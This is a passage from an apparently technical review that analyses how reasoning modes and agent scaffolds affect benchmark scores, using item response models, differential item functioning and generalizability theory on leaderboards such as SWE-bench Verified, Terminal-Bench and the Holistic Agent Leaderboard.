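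The surplus therefore depends on α. It is 0.74 logits at α = 0.83 and disappears at about 1.22. Meng and colleagues call α = 1 conservative because they estimated α at 0.83. But their method also returned 0.83 on simulated data with a true α of 1. The true value may well be close to 1, which would make the 0.40-logit surplus at α = 1 a reasonable central estimate rather than a conservative one.

The surplus also depends on which developers' models are included. Resampling individual models gives a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.60, but resampling the eleven developers gives −0.25 to 0.73 before the correction for bias. Without OpenAI's models, the uncorrected surplus falls from 0.45 to 0.15.

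Even a secure surplus wouldn't show the effect of reasoning, because newer models also differ from older ones in size, training data and much else. Among the newer models, the 32 trained to reason had a further surplus of 0.29 logits over the rest, but this figure was slightly negative in an earlier, less complete set of models. Comparisons between models can be very misleading. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found that reasoning models scored far lower than separately trained chat models on a trait it calls "warm restraint", but that switching reasoning on and off within 11 models had no clear overall effect.

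The LiveCodeBench data include Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi k1.6 in both a basic and a thinking mode. Meng and colleagues pooled each pair to check that duplicates hadn't distorted their result. Comparing the two modes would test the effect of reasoning more directly, though only for these three models.

### Does sensitivity to reasoning load depend on ability?

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* examined whether questions that demand more reasoning affect strong and weak models differently, using its 1,000 models and MMLU's 3,153 STEM questions. A program estimated each question's reasoning load from the longest chain of logical operations in its wording. The study then calculated how steeply each model's success fell as the load increased.

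MMLU's four-option format could explain why stronger models seemed to lose much more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and slope. A weak model that is already guessing can't fall much below 25%. Simulated data with this floor and no real difference in sensitivity gave an even stronger correlation of −0.90.

After the study built the floor into its response model, an increase of one standard deviation in reasoning load lowered the log-odds of success by 0.30 for a model of average ability and by 0.39 for a model one unit more able. The difference of 0.086 logits is small, and its narrow interval (0.079 to 0.093) understates the uncertainty. Each question already has its own discrimination in the equation, and slightly lower discriminations for high-load questions would produce exactly the same predictions. The estimate therefore relies on the study's prior assumptions about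 discrimination, a problem similar to the one in *CurveShift*.

### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published a formal DIF test of the same models with and without reasoning. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) have suitable data in *GIM*. They tested 52 combinations of model and thinking level on 820 problems and fitted a two-parameter item response model. Gemma 4 31B's estimated ability was −0.85 with thinking off and 0.17 at the medium level. But they kept each problem's difficulty and discrimination fixed across thinking levels, so their analysis, like PromptEval, assumes invariance rather than testing it.

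The data of Ariel and colleagues may be better suited, because all 29 models answered the same questions with chain of thought and in both direct conditions, under 24 templates. If the templates work roughly like repeated runs, then based on the earlier approximations for 30 unrelated models, such a panel could detect a shift of about 0.6 logits in a single item. In practice the smallest detectable shift would be larger, because the models come from only five families and often fail when forced to answer directly.

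An analyst could count the steps in each reference solution beforehand and test whether the shift in difficulty grows with the count, which would avoid relying on single items. Fitting this relationship on some model families and checking it on the others would show whether reasoning changes item difficulty in the same way for different models.

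## How much of an agent's score comes from the scaffold?

Switching reasoning on changes what a model writes before it answers. A scaffold also controls what the model sees, what it can do and when it stops. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold's work into six parts: presenting the environment to the model, choosing what enters its context, running the loop of steps and retries, carrying out the model's actions, storing files and notes, and checking the results.

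Suppose two scaffolds run the same model on a bug in a large program. One offers only a command line and stops when the conversation no longer fits in the model's context. The other has search and editing tools, summarises older steps, generates three patches and submits the one that passes the most tests. If only the second fixes the bug, the model's weights can't explain the difference, so a leaderboard score reflects the model and scaffold together.

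Changing part of a scaffold can greatly affect an agent's score when context is limited. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model's context to 20,480 tokens and compared two versions of one scaffold. The second version shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. With it, the model completely solved 72 of 169 tasks, compared with 43 with the first version. A scaffold that uses more tokens doesn't always score higher, though. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one scaffold and 52.1% in another that used about 65 times as many input tokens.

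### A controlled comparison on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on the same 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Of these, 53 were Level 1 questions and 86 were harder Level 2 questions. Each model had three attempts at each question in each scaffold, or 6,255 planned runs in all. The scaffolds were:

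- ReAct, a single loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting;
- planner-actor-rater, in which one role plans, another acts, and a third reviews the result and can send it back;
- planner-then-executor, in which the model first writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The table shows accuracy on Level 2, leaving out runs that ended because of one software fault.

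| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace registered four predictions before collecting the data. The first was that at least one model would score at least 10 points higher on Level 1 in its best scaffold than in its worst. It held, because Haiku scored 46% in two scaffolds and 23% in planner-then-executor.

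The second prediction was that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffold. Excluding the faulty runs, this was roughly true on Level 1, but not on Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap of any model, at 28 points. Its gap is also the largest in log-odds, so the result isn't just because scores near the floor or ceiling can't change as much.

Starace also expected planner-actor-rater to beat ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1. On Level 2, it clearly beat ReAct for the three Claude models, but its advantage was small and uncertain for Gemini and GPT-5.5. The last prediction, that planner-then-executor would do best on questions with attached documents, failed. Of ten comparisons with ReAct, four contradicted it and one supported it, but that support disappeared when the faulty runs were excluded. However, only 16 questions had attached documents, and several models got nearly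 all or very few of them right.

The 28-point gap depends heavily on how one treats 314 runs that ended with an error code from Anthropic's service. All of them were Claude runs in the two scaffolds with a planner. Counting them as failures halves the gap for Opus to 14 points. The error occurred after the software had trimmed older steps to save space, so it probably affected long runs on hard questions more than others. Leaving those runs out makes the two scaffolds' scores too high, and counting them as failures makes the scores too low, so the true gap is probably somewhere in between.

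ReAct also had a full web browser where the others had web search, and it lacked their text editor, so comparing it with them mixes the effect of the loop with that of the tools. The two scaffolds with a planner had identical tools, and which one scored higher depended on the model. On Level 2, Haiku scored 26 points higher with planner-actor-rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor. The 95% intervals for both differences exclude zero.

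A test across all five models confirmed that scaffold effects differ between models, with a χ² of at least 81 on eight degrees of freedom however Starace treated the faulty runs. The test overstates the evidence because it treats a model's three attempts at a question as independent after adjusting for the question's difficulty. But even if the three attempts always agreed, dividing the statistic by three would leave about 27, which is still significant at the 0.1% level.

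Starace had planned to let the models reason before answering but switched reasoning off to limit costs. A planning step gives these models space to reason that they otherwise lack, so these gaps may be larger than they would be with reasoning on.

### Scaffolds that people actually use

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found much smaller differences between three widely used coding scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They ran seven models in all three and repeated many of the runs unchanged to measure how much scores vary by chance.

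Four of the models attempted 447 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. In eight of the twelve comparisons (three pairs of scaffolds for each model), the 90% interval ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2, even though one sends the model the most text at each step and the other sends the least.

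The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. This deficit was associated with responses that hit the output limit, which OpenCode doesn't continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on a separate set of the 45 hardest tasks. That lead is less certain because it is the largest of 21 comparisons on a small set. On the 447 other tasks, OpenCode led by only 1.8 points with the same model.

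The effect of a scaffold on the score therefore varies. Mature coding scaffolds can give nearly the same score when the model has enough context and output length. Scores differ more when a limit on either constrains the model, as in the Lewis and Qwen cases, or when the scaffolds organise the work in very different ways, as in Starace's experiment.

### Models and scaffolds on public leaderboards

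Public leaderboards contain many more models and scaffolds than these experiments, but developers choose which ones to combine. In Bulut's data from SWE-bench Verified, 93 of 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of 65 scaffolds were run with only one model. If a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, the results can't show which one is responsible for a good score.

Even identifying the pairs is difficult. *Coding Agents Have Converged* analysed an earlier copy of the same leaderboard and found a single usable model name for only 61 of its 134 entries. Among models with at least two scaffolds, the median difference between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared in nine scaffolds, solved between 168 and 317 of 500 tasks depending on the scaffold, a difference of 29.8 points. By comparison, the top thirty entries span only 8.8 points.

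Some of this range comes from changes that the entries' names don't show. Three entries that combine Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an agent from the company EPAM solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Between submissions, the developers may have improved the scaffold or allowed more attempts. A team with a better scaffold may also have spent more effort on prompts or had earlier access to a model, so these differences aren't estimates of the effect of changing only the scaffold.

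### Do the two abilities add up?

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, extend the Rasch model by splitting an agent's ability into two parts:

P(success) = logistic(θₘ + θₛ − bⱼ),

where θₘ belongs to the model, θₛ to the scaffold and bⱼ to the task. If one scaffold is 0.5 logits better than another for one model, the equation makes it 0.5 logits better for every model. This additivity is useful because it allows predictions for pairs that nobody has tested.

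Ge and colleagues conclude that the two abilities combine without interaction. They tested this by predicting held-out results and calculating the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. On SWE-bench Verified, adding the abilities gave an AUC of 0.939. But an equation that lets some models benefit more than others from a good scaffold also gave 0.939, and using only the larger of the two abilities, or only the smaller, gave 0.937.

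This test barely distinguishes these equations, because most of the AUC comes from knowing which tasks are hard. Bulut found that, within a single run, ranking the tasks by difficulty alone gives an AUC of 0.92. Gaps in the data also hide interactions between models and scaffolds. In Ge and colleagues' four-benchmark analysis, 46 of the 72 scaffolds occur only once. The estimated ability of such a scaffold, θₛ, can take whatever value fits its one agent, so it absorbs any interaction. Ge and colleagues warn that additivity may fail as developers train more models together with specialised scaffolds.

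*Coding Agents Have Converged* reached the opposite conclusion from the same leaderboard. It measured the gap between two scaffolds with one model, measured it again with a second model, and took the difference between the two gaps. If scaffold and model effects add, this difference should be near zero. It was significant in six of nine tests after correction for multiple testing. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, EPAM's agent solved 95 more tasks than the SWE-agent scaffold, but with Claude Sonnet 4 it solved only 51 more.

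A difference of that kind can be a ceiling effect, because two scaffolds can differ by fewer tasks with a stronger model even if their effects add exactly in log-odds. A ceiling effect can't reverse which scaffold does better, but the study found two such reversals. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EPAM's agent did better than two other scaffolds, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, but with GPT-4o it did worse than both.

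The reversals are less certain than their p-values (below 0.001) suggest. Bulut reports that with GPT-4o, EPAM's agent solved 26% of tasks and the other two solved 38% to 39%. The interaction with Agentless was 15.1 points, so EPAM's lead over Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet must have been only 2 or 3 points. EPAM's three entries with Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by up to 23 points, so which scaffold leads depends on which entry one uses. The significance tests omit this uncertainty because they resample the tasks but treat the submitted runs as fixed. EPAM's poor result with GPT-4o is better evidence than the reversals that its agent suited one model more than the other.

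The study also reports that an additive equation explains 98.9% of the variance in scores among 20 scaffold-model pairs. This gives little support to Ge and colleagues, because with ten scaffolds and seven models, the equation has 16 free parameters for 20 scores. It would explain about 79% of the variance in random numbers.

### Dividing up the variance

Bulut turned additivity into something one can test by giving each run a term of its own:

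ln[P/(1 − P)] = μₘ + γₛ + δₐ − bⱼ.

Here μₘ is the model's ability, γₛ is the scaffold's ability, and bⱼ is the task's difficulty. The pair term δₐ is the part of run *a*'s ability that μₘ and γₛ don't account for. Bulut treats μ, γ and δ as random draws from normal distributions and estimates the variance of each. Setting the variance of δ to zero gives Ge and colleagues' additive equation, so a likelihood-ratio test can check whether δ is needed.

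The table shows each part's share of the variance in ability, with 95% bootstrap intervals where Bulut reports them. The "crossed" rows include only models tested with at least two scaffolds and scaffolds tested with at least two models.

| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 crossed | 81% (54–93) | 14% (2–39) | 5% (2–14) |
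| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% (82–93) | 8% (4–14) | 4% (2–6) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 crossed | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is the least trustworthy because some models and scaffolds appear only once. Suppose a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, and their run is 1 logit better than average. Nothing in the data shows where that logit came from, so the split rests on the assumption that each part contributes in proportion to its estimated variance, which gives about 0.53 to the model, 0.38 to the scaffold and 0.09 to the pair. These numbers could be mistaken for a finding about this run.

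In the crossed runs, the scaffold's share falls from 38% to 14%, mainly because the ten crossed models differ more in ability. The model variance rose from 1.66 to 5.11, while the scaffold variance fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the scaffold's share would have been 30%. The standard deviation between scaffolds is more informative than the share. In the crossed runs it is about 0.9 logits, enough to raise the success rate on a task from 50% to about 71%.

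Results from other experiments also depend on which models they include. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models, from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, in four scaffolds across many benchmarks. The range of model effects was 5.2 times that of scaffold effects. *DeltaScience* (2026), a set of scientific tasks, compared models that were closer in ability. Changing HY4's scaffold added 11.0 points, while replacing a weaker model with HY4 in the same scaffold added 5 or 6.

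*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) avoided the confounding by running five open models in all five of its scaffolds, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. The scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores. That is somewhat more than the 9% to 19% for scaffold and pair together in the last three rows of Bulut's table, but the benchmarks are different, and Bulut's figures are shares of the variance in ability, measured in log-odds, rather than in scores.

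### What the pair term contains

In Bulut's test, model and scaffold effects do not simply add on either leaderboard. In the crossed SWE-bench runs, dropping the model-scaffold pair term worsens the fit by a χ² of 184.9 with one degree of freedom. Dropping the scaffold term worsens it by only 2.6 (p = 0.11), so these runs don't clearly show that some scaffolds are better on average across models. On Terminal-Bench, where more models and scaffolds are crossed, the fit clearly needs both terms.

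A significant pair term may mean that scaffolds suit some models better than others, but it also includes differences between versions of a scaffold, different limits on attempts and anything else the labels hide. The three EPAM entries would produce a large pair variance even if every scaffold helped every model equally. Bulut found that repeated submissions with the same labels differ by more than measurement error can explain. The experiments of Starace and of Liu and Han are better evidence of a true model-scaffold interaction, because the experimenters knew which scaffold they were running. Wang and colleagues likewise found that no single scaffold was best for every model and task. The size of a particular interaction also depends on which models are tested. *Harness-Bench* (2026) crossed ten models with seven scaffolds, and removing one model cut the apparent advantage of a pair involving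 another model from 4.6 points to 1.9.

Faulty data can also look like an interaction. Bulut checked the task results of SWE-bench runs against the scores their developers reported and found two that disagreed badly. A Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported score of 69.6% had every task marked as unsolved, and a Claude 3.7 Sonnet run with a reported 52.8% had 89.8% marked as unsolved. Including these two files among 168 raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67. Other runs of the same scaffold kept the estimate of its ability from falling, so the equation could explain a score of zero only as a very poor match between model and scaffold. Bulut removed both files, but only 41 runs had reported scores to check against. If the other 127 have errors at the same rate, about six more files are wrong.

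Bulut tested the method by simulating 160 leaderboards with known abilities, each with 15 models and six scaffolds. The estimated variances were usually close to the true ones. For example, when the true variances were 0.64 for scaffolds and 1.00 for pairs, the average estimates were 0.75 and 0.83. Estimates of individual scaffolds' abilities were less reliable, correlating at only 0.57 with the true abilities when scaffolds differed little and pair effects were large.

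These simulations support the results for the crossed runs more than those for the full SWE-bench leaderboard. Each simulated leaderboard included runs for 30% or 60% of the possible model-scaffold pairs. The real one has 111 models and 65 scaffolds, or 7,215 possible pairs, and its 166 runs cover about 2% of them. The simulations also left out developers' choices about which scaffold to use with which model.

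### Why additive predictions still work

Bulut also predicted the scores of runs left out of the analysis by adding the estimated abilities of the model and the scaffold. The average error was 4.1 percentage points on Terminal-Bench when both had appeared in other runs, and 7.4 points on SWE-bench for pairs that hadn't appeared together. These predictions were good even though additivity clearly fails.

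The test checks whether departures from additivity are larger than measurement error, which is small when each agent attempts hundreds of tasks. On SWE-bench, the standard deviation of the pair term is 0.54 logits, nearly four times the standard error of a typical agent's ability estimate. Departures of that size are easy to detect, but they are much smaller than the differences between models (standard deviation 1.29 logits).

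They also have a limited effect on the average score. On Terminal-Bench, the pair term has a standard deviation of 0.31 logits, so a typical departure is about 0.25 logits. This changes the success rate by 6 points on a task the agent solves half the time, but only about 1 point on a task it solves 5% or 95% of the time. Over a mixture of tasks, the average might move by 3 or 4 points. In Bulut's simulations, the error for untested pairs rose from about 5 points to about 14 when the pair term's standard deviation rose from 0.3 to 1.0 logits.

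Good predictions are therefore weak evidence for additivity, and knowing the scaffold adds little to their accuracy. Ignoring the scaffold and predicting that a model will score the average of its other runs gives an error of 7.2 points on SWE-bench, slightly less than with the additive equation. On Terminal-Bench the error is 4.9 points, and knowing the scaffold reduces it by less than a point. An average error of 4 to 7 points is small enough to roughly predict the score of a new model and scaffold pair, but too large to rank the top thirty SWE-bench entries, which all lie within 8.8 points of one another.

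### One difficulty for every scaffold

The equations of Ge and colleagues and of Bulut differ in the pair term, but both rely on the stronger assumption that each task has a single difficulty bⱼ, whichever scaffold the agent uses. In both, a better scaffold raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task, as a better template does in PromptEval. The pair term doesn't change this, because δₐ is also the same for every task in a run.

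Suppose scaffold B has a better browser and a worse editor than scaffold A, which makes half the tasks in a benchmark 1 logit easier and the other half 1 logit harder. A model that solved every task half the time in A still averages 50% in B, so both equations would give the two scaffolds the same ability. Neither equation has a parameter for the 2-logit change in relative difficulty between the two halves.

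These analyses therefore can't detect DIF between scaffolds, however many runs they include. A test for it would replace bⱼ with a separate difficulty bⱼₛ for each task in each scaffold and check whether the fit improves, using language models that were run in both scaffolds. It would also have to let discrimination vary between tasks, because otherwise a general change in ability could be mistaken for DIF, as in the language study. Bulut found that a two-parameter model fits the SWE-bench results much better than the Rasch model, though the two models rank the agents almost identically.

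Opposite scaffold effects can cancel out in an average score. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) found no clear average difference between two scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.8, although one scored 9.0 points lower than the other on repository tasks and 23.7 points higher on contest problems.

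## Does changing the scaffold change which tasks are solved and which model leads?

To measure both DIF between scaffolds and model-scaffold interaction, an analyst needs results for individual tasks and an equation with a separate term for each effect. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in the 1960s, provides such an equation.

Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, explain the theory with a clinical exam in which examiners watch students treat simulated patients. A student's mark depends on the student, the examiner, the patient and the case. The last three are facets, the theory's term for sources of variation outside the student. A student's universe score is the average mark they would get over all possible examiners, patients and cases. An analyst estimates how much of the variance in marks comes from the students, from each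 facet and from their interactions.

What counts as error depends on the claim. An examiner who takes five marks off everyone doesn't affect the students' ranking, but can change who passes. An examiner who is strict only with some students affects both. For claims about rankings, only the interactions between students and facets such as the examiner count as error. For claims about the marks themselves, the facets' own effects count too.

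For AI agents, the models take the place of the students, and the facets are tasks and scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fit this equation to each benchmark:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = c + Mₘ + Tⱼ + Sₛ + MTₘⱼ + TSⱼₛ + MSₘₛ.

P is the chance that model *m* solves task *j* in scaffold *s*. M, T and S are the overall effects of the model, task and scaffold, and two-letter terms are their interactions. Averaged over models, the gap in log-odds between tasks 1 and 2 is (T₁ − T₂) + (TS₁ₛ − TS₂ₛ). Only the second bracket depends on the scaffold, so the task-scaffold interaction is the DIF term missing from the previous section's equations. Averaged over tasks, the gap between models 1 and 2 is (M₁ − M₂) + (MS₁ₛ − MS₂ₛ). A new scaffold reverses the models' order if the model-scaffold interaction outweighs the difference in their overall abilities.

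### Ranking models and ranking systems

Write V(M) for the variance of the model effects, and likewise for the other terms. If every model attempts *t* tasks in each of *k* scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

V(M) / [V(M) + V(MT)/t + V(MS)/k + V(e)/(tk)].

V(e) covers everything left over, including luck. A reliability of 1 means the ranking would stay the same with other tasks and scaffolds of the same kind, and 0 means the ranking contains no information about the models.

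Someone choosing a finished product wants to rank complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold. A scaffold that suits one model is then a real advantage, so V(S) and V(MS) count as signal. The only error comes from the choice of tasks and from luck:

[V(M) + V(S) + V(MS)] / [V(M) + V(S) + V(MS) + (V(MT) + V(TS) + V(e))/t].

Suppose V(M), V(MT) and V(TS) are 1, V(S) and V(MS) are 0.5, and V(e) is 3.3. With 100 tasks, reliability is 0.97 for systems but only 0.65 for models tested in one scaffold. Using 1,000 tasks would raise the reliability for models only to 0.66, because adding tasks does not average out V(MS). Adding a second scaffold with the original 100 tasks would raise it to 0.78.

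Hardy and colleagues also define inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how closely two scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks:

[V(M) + V(MT)/t] / [V(M) + V(MT)/t + V(MS) + V(e)/t].

V(MT) counts as signal here because both scaffolds use the same tasks. In the example, inter-scaffold reliability is also 0.65.

### Results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Most of the data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs agents on nine benchmarks with common evaluation software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) introduced it with 21,730 runs of nine models, which cost about $40,000. Hardy and colleagues used a later version with 29,923 results from 54 models and 13 scaffolds, counting a model run at two reasoning levels as two models. They also analysed 13 benchmarks from the Harbor Index, but these have only three to eight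 tasks each, and they used them only to check a pooled analysis. The reliability figures below therefore describe the nine HAL benchmarks.

The last two columns of the table give the share of all variance, including luck, that comes from each interaction.

| Benchmark | Models | Model-scaffold pairs | Reliability, systems | Reliability, models | Task-scaffold share | Task-model share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
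| AssistantBench (web research) | 18 | 30 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing scientific results) | 34 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.5% | 6.3% |
| GAIA | 21 | 34 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 3.6% | 10.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (tasks on live websites) | 13 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 16.3% | 2.3% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 17 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 19 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 4.6% | 2.1% |
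| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 23 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 10.1% | 3.3% |
| USACO (programming contests) | 13 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 17.2% | 11.6% |

All nine benchmarks rank systems reliably, with reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994, but their reliability for models ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability for models only slightly. The largest increase would be 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, while Online-Mind2Web would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

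Inter-scaffold reliability ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). If abilities are normally distributed, these estimates imply that two randomly chosen models would keep their order in a new scaffold about 55% of the time on Online-Mind2Web and 82% of the time on CORE-Bench Hard.

These values almost equal the model reliabilities for the same benchmarks, 0.148 and 0.841. The formulas give that result when each model runs in only one scaffold, so the model column seems to list reliabilities for that case. Averaging over two scaffolds would raise 0.148 to about 0.26 and 0.841 to about 0.91.

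None of these figures shows whether a score itself would stay the same. When Hardy and colleagues counted shifts common to all models as error, reliability was lower on every benchmark and near zero on several. Claiming that a model exceeds a fixed threshold therefore requires much better evidence than claiming that it beats another model.

### How much do these estimates depend on sparse data?

CORE-Bench Hard, SciCode and τ-bench Airline have three scaffolds each, and the other six benchmarks have two. Only models that ran in more than one scaffold can show how far an advantage depends on the scaffold. SWE-bench Verified Mini has two such models, and USACO has one.

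With so little overlap, the results depend heavily on the prior, which is the analyst's assumption, made before seeing the data, about which variances are plausible. Hardy and colleagues gave every standard deviation the same prior. Without any data, this would put the reliability for models at around 0.5, because V(M) and V(MS) would be equally likely to be the larger. The estimate of 0.543 for SWE-bench Verified Mini may therefore reflect the prior more than the benchmark's scaffolds.

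The prior also affects the system column. Two scaffolds provide only one difference from which to estimate the variance V(S), which counts as signal. On AssistantBench, a standard fit without priors attributes 0% of the variance to scaffolds, while the Bayesian fit attributes 18%.

SciCode's high reliability has a different weakness, because it was calculated from log-odds, which stretch small differences between scores near zero. None of the tested models solved as many as a tenth of the 65 tasks, and solving four tasks instead of one raises a model's score by 1.4 logits. SciCode's reliability is lower when calculated from the raw scores.

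The contrast between Online-Mind2Web and CORE-Bench Hard is better supported, because ten models ran in both scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web and CORE-Bench Hard has 56 pairs. Their intervals don't overlap either, although these are the two most extreme of nine estimates. The contrast arises mainly because the models tested on Online-Mind2Web are much closer in ability, so a scaffold effect of similar size reorders them more easily. The published variance shares imply that V(MS) is about 0.3 on Online-Mind2Web and 0.2 on CORE-Bench Hard, while V(M) is about 0.1 and 1.4 respectively.

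Experiments with more scaffolds can also give very uncertain estimates. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) crossed models with four scaffolds and four benchmarks, and reports a reliability of 0.251 for the model ranking, with an interval from 0 to 0.879.

### Do scaffolds change which tasks are solved?

Hardy and colleagues also fitted one equation to all nine benchmarks, which gives a more precise estimate of the task-scaffold interaction. That interaction has a standard deviation of 1.03 logits (95% interval 0.93 to 1.14), compared with 0.88 (0.75 to 1.01) for the task-model interaction. They report an 84% probability that task-specific variation is larger across scaffolds than across models.

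A standard deviation of 1.03 implies a lot of DIF. When an agent switches scaffolds, a task's difficulty changes relative to the benchmark average by the difference between two such interaction terms. This change has a standard deviation of about 1.46 logits and an average size of 1.16, enough to raise a success rate from 50% to 76%. About two-thirds of tasks would shift by more than 0.64 logits, the ETS threshold for large DIF. The average shift is close to the 1.14 logits between languages on MGSM.

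How the task-scaffold interaction compares with the task-model interaction is less certain than its size. When each benchmark is analyzed separately, the task-scaffold share is larger on five benchmarks and the task-model share is larger on four. One of the five is USACO, where only one model was run with both scaffolds, so one lucky or unlucky run could account for much of the estimate.

The estimates also depend on the method of analysis. Four kinds of regression put the task-scaffold share of the pooled variance at 5% to 7% and the task-model share at 0.4% to 5%. A fifth method, based on distances between results, reverses the order, with 14% for task-scaffold and 24% for task-model. This reversal isn't strong evidence, because the data contain 18,856 combinations of task and model with fewer than two results each on average. Hardy and colleagues also note that the method tends to count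 unexplained variation as interaction.

A scaffold's effect on a task may also depend on the model. Few combinations of task, model and scaffold ran more than once, so the analysis can't separate this three-way interaction from chance. The main equation puts both into V(e), which is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29. When Hardy and colleagues added a separate term for each combination, the reliabilities barely changed, as expected, because the formula divides this variance by the number of tasks. This shows that the rankings don't depend on how the interaction is treated, but the interaction could still be large.

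As in the language study, some of the apparent DIF could come from differences in discrimination between tasks, which the equation leaves out. Some could also come from website changes, because Online-Mind2Web uses live sites. If a site changed between the two scaffolds' runs, its tasks would seem to depend on the scaffold.

The best agents on SWE-bench Verified solve many of the same tasks, but this is weak evidence that scaffolds change little. *Coding Agents Have Converged* compared pairs among the 16 highest-scoring agents. In the median pair, the stronger agent solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved, compared with the 77.4% expected if each agent's successes fell on random tasks. Because tasks differ in difficulty, successes would overlap more than that even with considerable differential item functioning (DIF). The ten best agents all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks,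 and on a task that every agent solves comfortably, a shift of one logit hardly changes the result. Neighbouring entries in the top thirty typically differed by one task in total score, yet disagreed on 61 individual tasks. Chance, the models and the scaffolds could all have contributed to those disagreements.

### Why do other studies find that the model matters most?

Where models and scaffolds were crossed in Bulut's data, the model accounted for 81% to 91% of the variance in ability. In the pooled analysis of HAL, by contrast, models and scaffolds are about equally likely to have the larger variance, partly because the scaffold variance is so uncertain. The 95% interval for the scaffold standard deviation is 0.06 to 1.74 logits.

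The two studies also report different quantities. A scaffold that helps every model equally lowers the model's share of variance in Bulut's results, but it does not affect inter-scaffold reliability. To compare the studies, the table puts their variances into the same formula, ignoring the small errors from the choice of tasks and luck. For a typical HAL benchmark, it adds the general and benchmark-specific variances from the pooled analysis.

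| Data | Model variance | Model-scaffold variance | Implied inter-scaffold reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs (Bulut) | 5.11 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs (Bulut) | 2.40 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Typical HAL benchmark (Hardy and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

HAL and the crossed SWE-bench runs differ most in how much their models vary. If HAL's models had varied as much as the SWE-bench models, the same model-scaffold variance would have given a reliability of 0.92 instead of 0.67. Bulut's SWE-bench entries span almost three years of progress, from October 2023 to September 2026. The HAL models are closer together, and some differ only in their reasoning level.

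The choice of scaffolds probably explains some of the rest. HAL usually pairs a general-purpose scaffold with one built for the benchmark, and these differ more than two typical coding agents do. The benchmarks also differ. Bulut studied only software and command-line tasks, while HAL includes web browsing and customer service.

Two further results from Bulut support the high reliabilities in the first two rows. In 15 cases, two models were both run in the same two SWE-bench scaffolds. The models' order differed between the scaffolds in two of these cases, both times with small gaps between their scores. With a reliability of 0.94, about 11% of cases should reverse, or one or two of the 15. On Terminal-Bench, Bulut estimated 25 models' abilities without using any runs in the benchmark's reference scaffold, and these estimates correlated at 0.95 with their abilities in that scaffold.

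A large gap between models usually remains when the scaffold changes, but a small one often doesn't. This is a weaker claim than that of Ge and colleagues, who say that model and scaffold abilities simply add, in which case the order would change only by chance. Bulut's equation gives each task the same difficulty in every scaffold, so the stable rankings don't contradict the evidence of DIF from HAL.

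### Predicting results in a new scaffold

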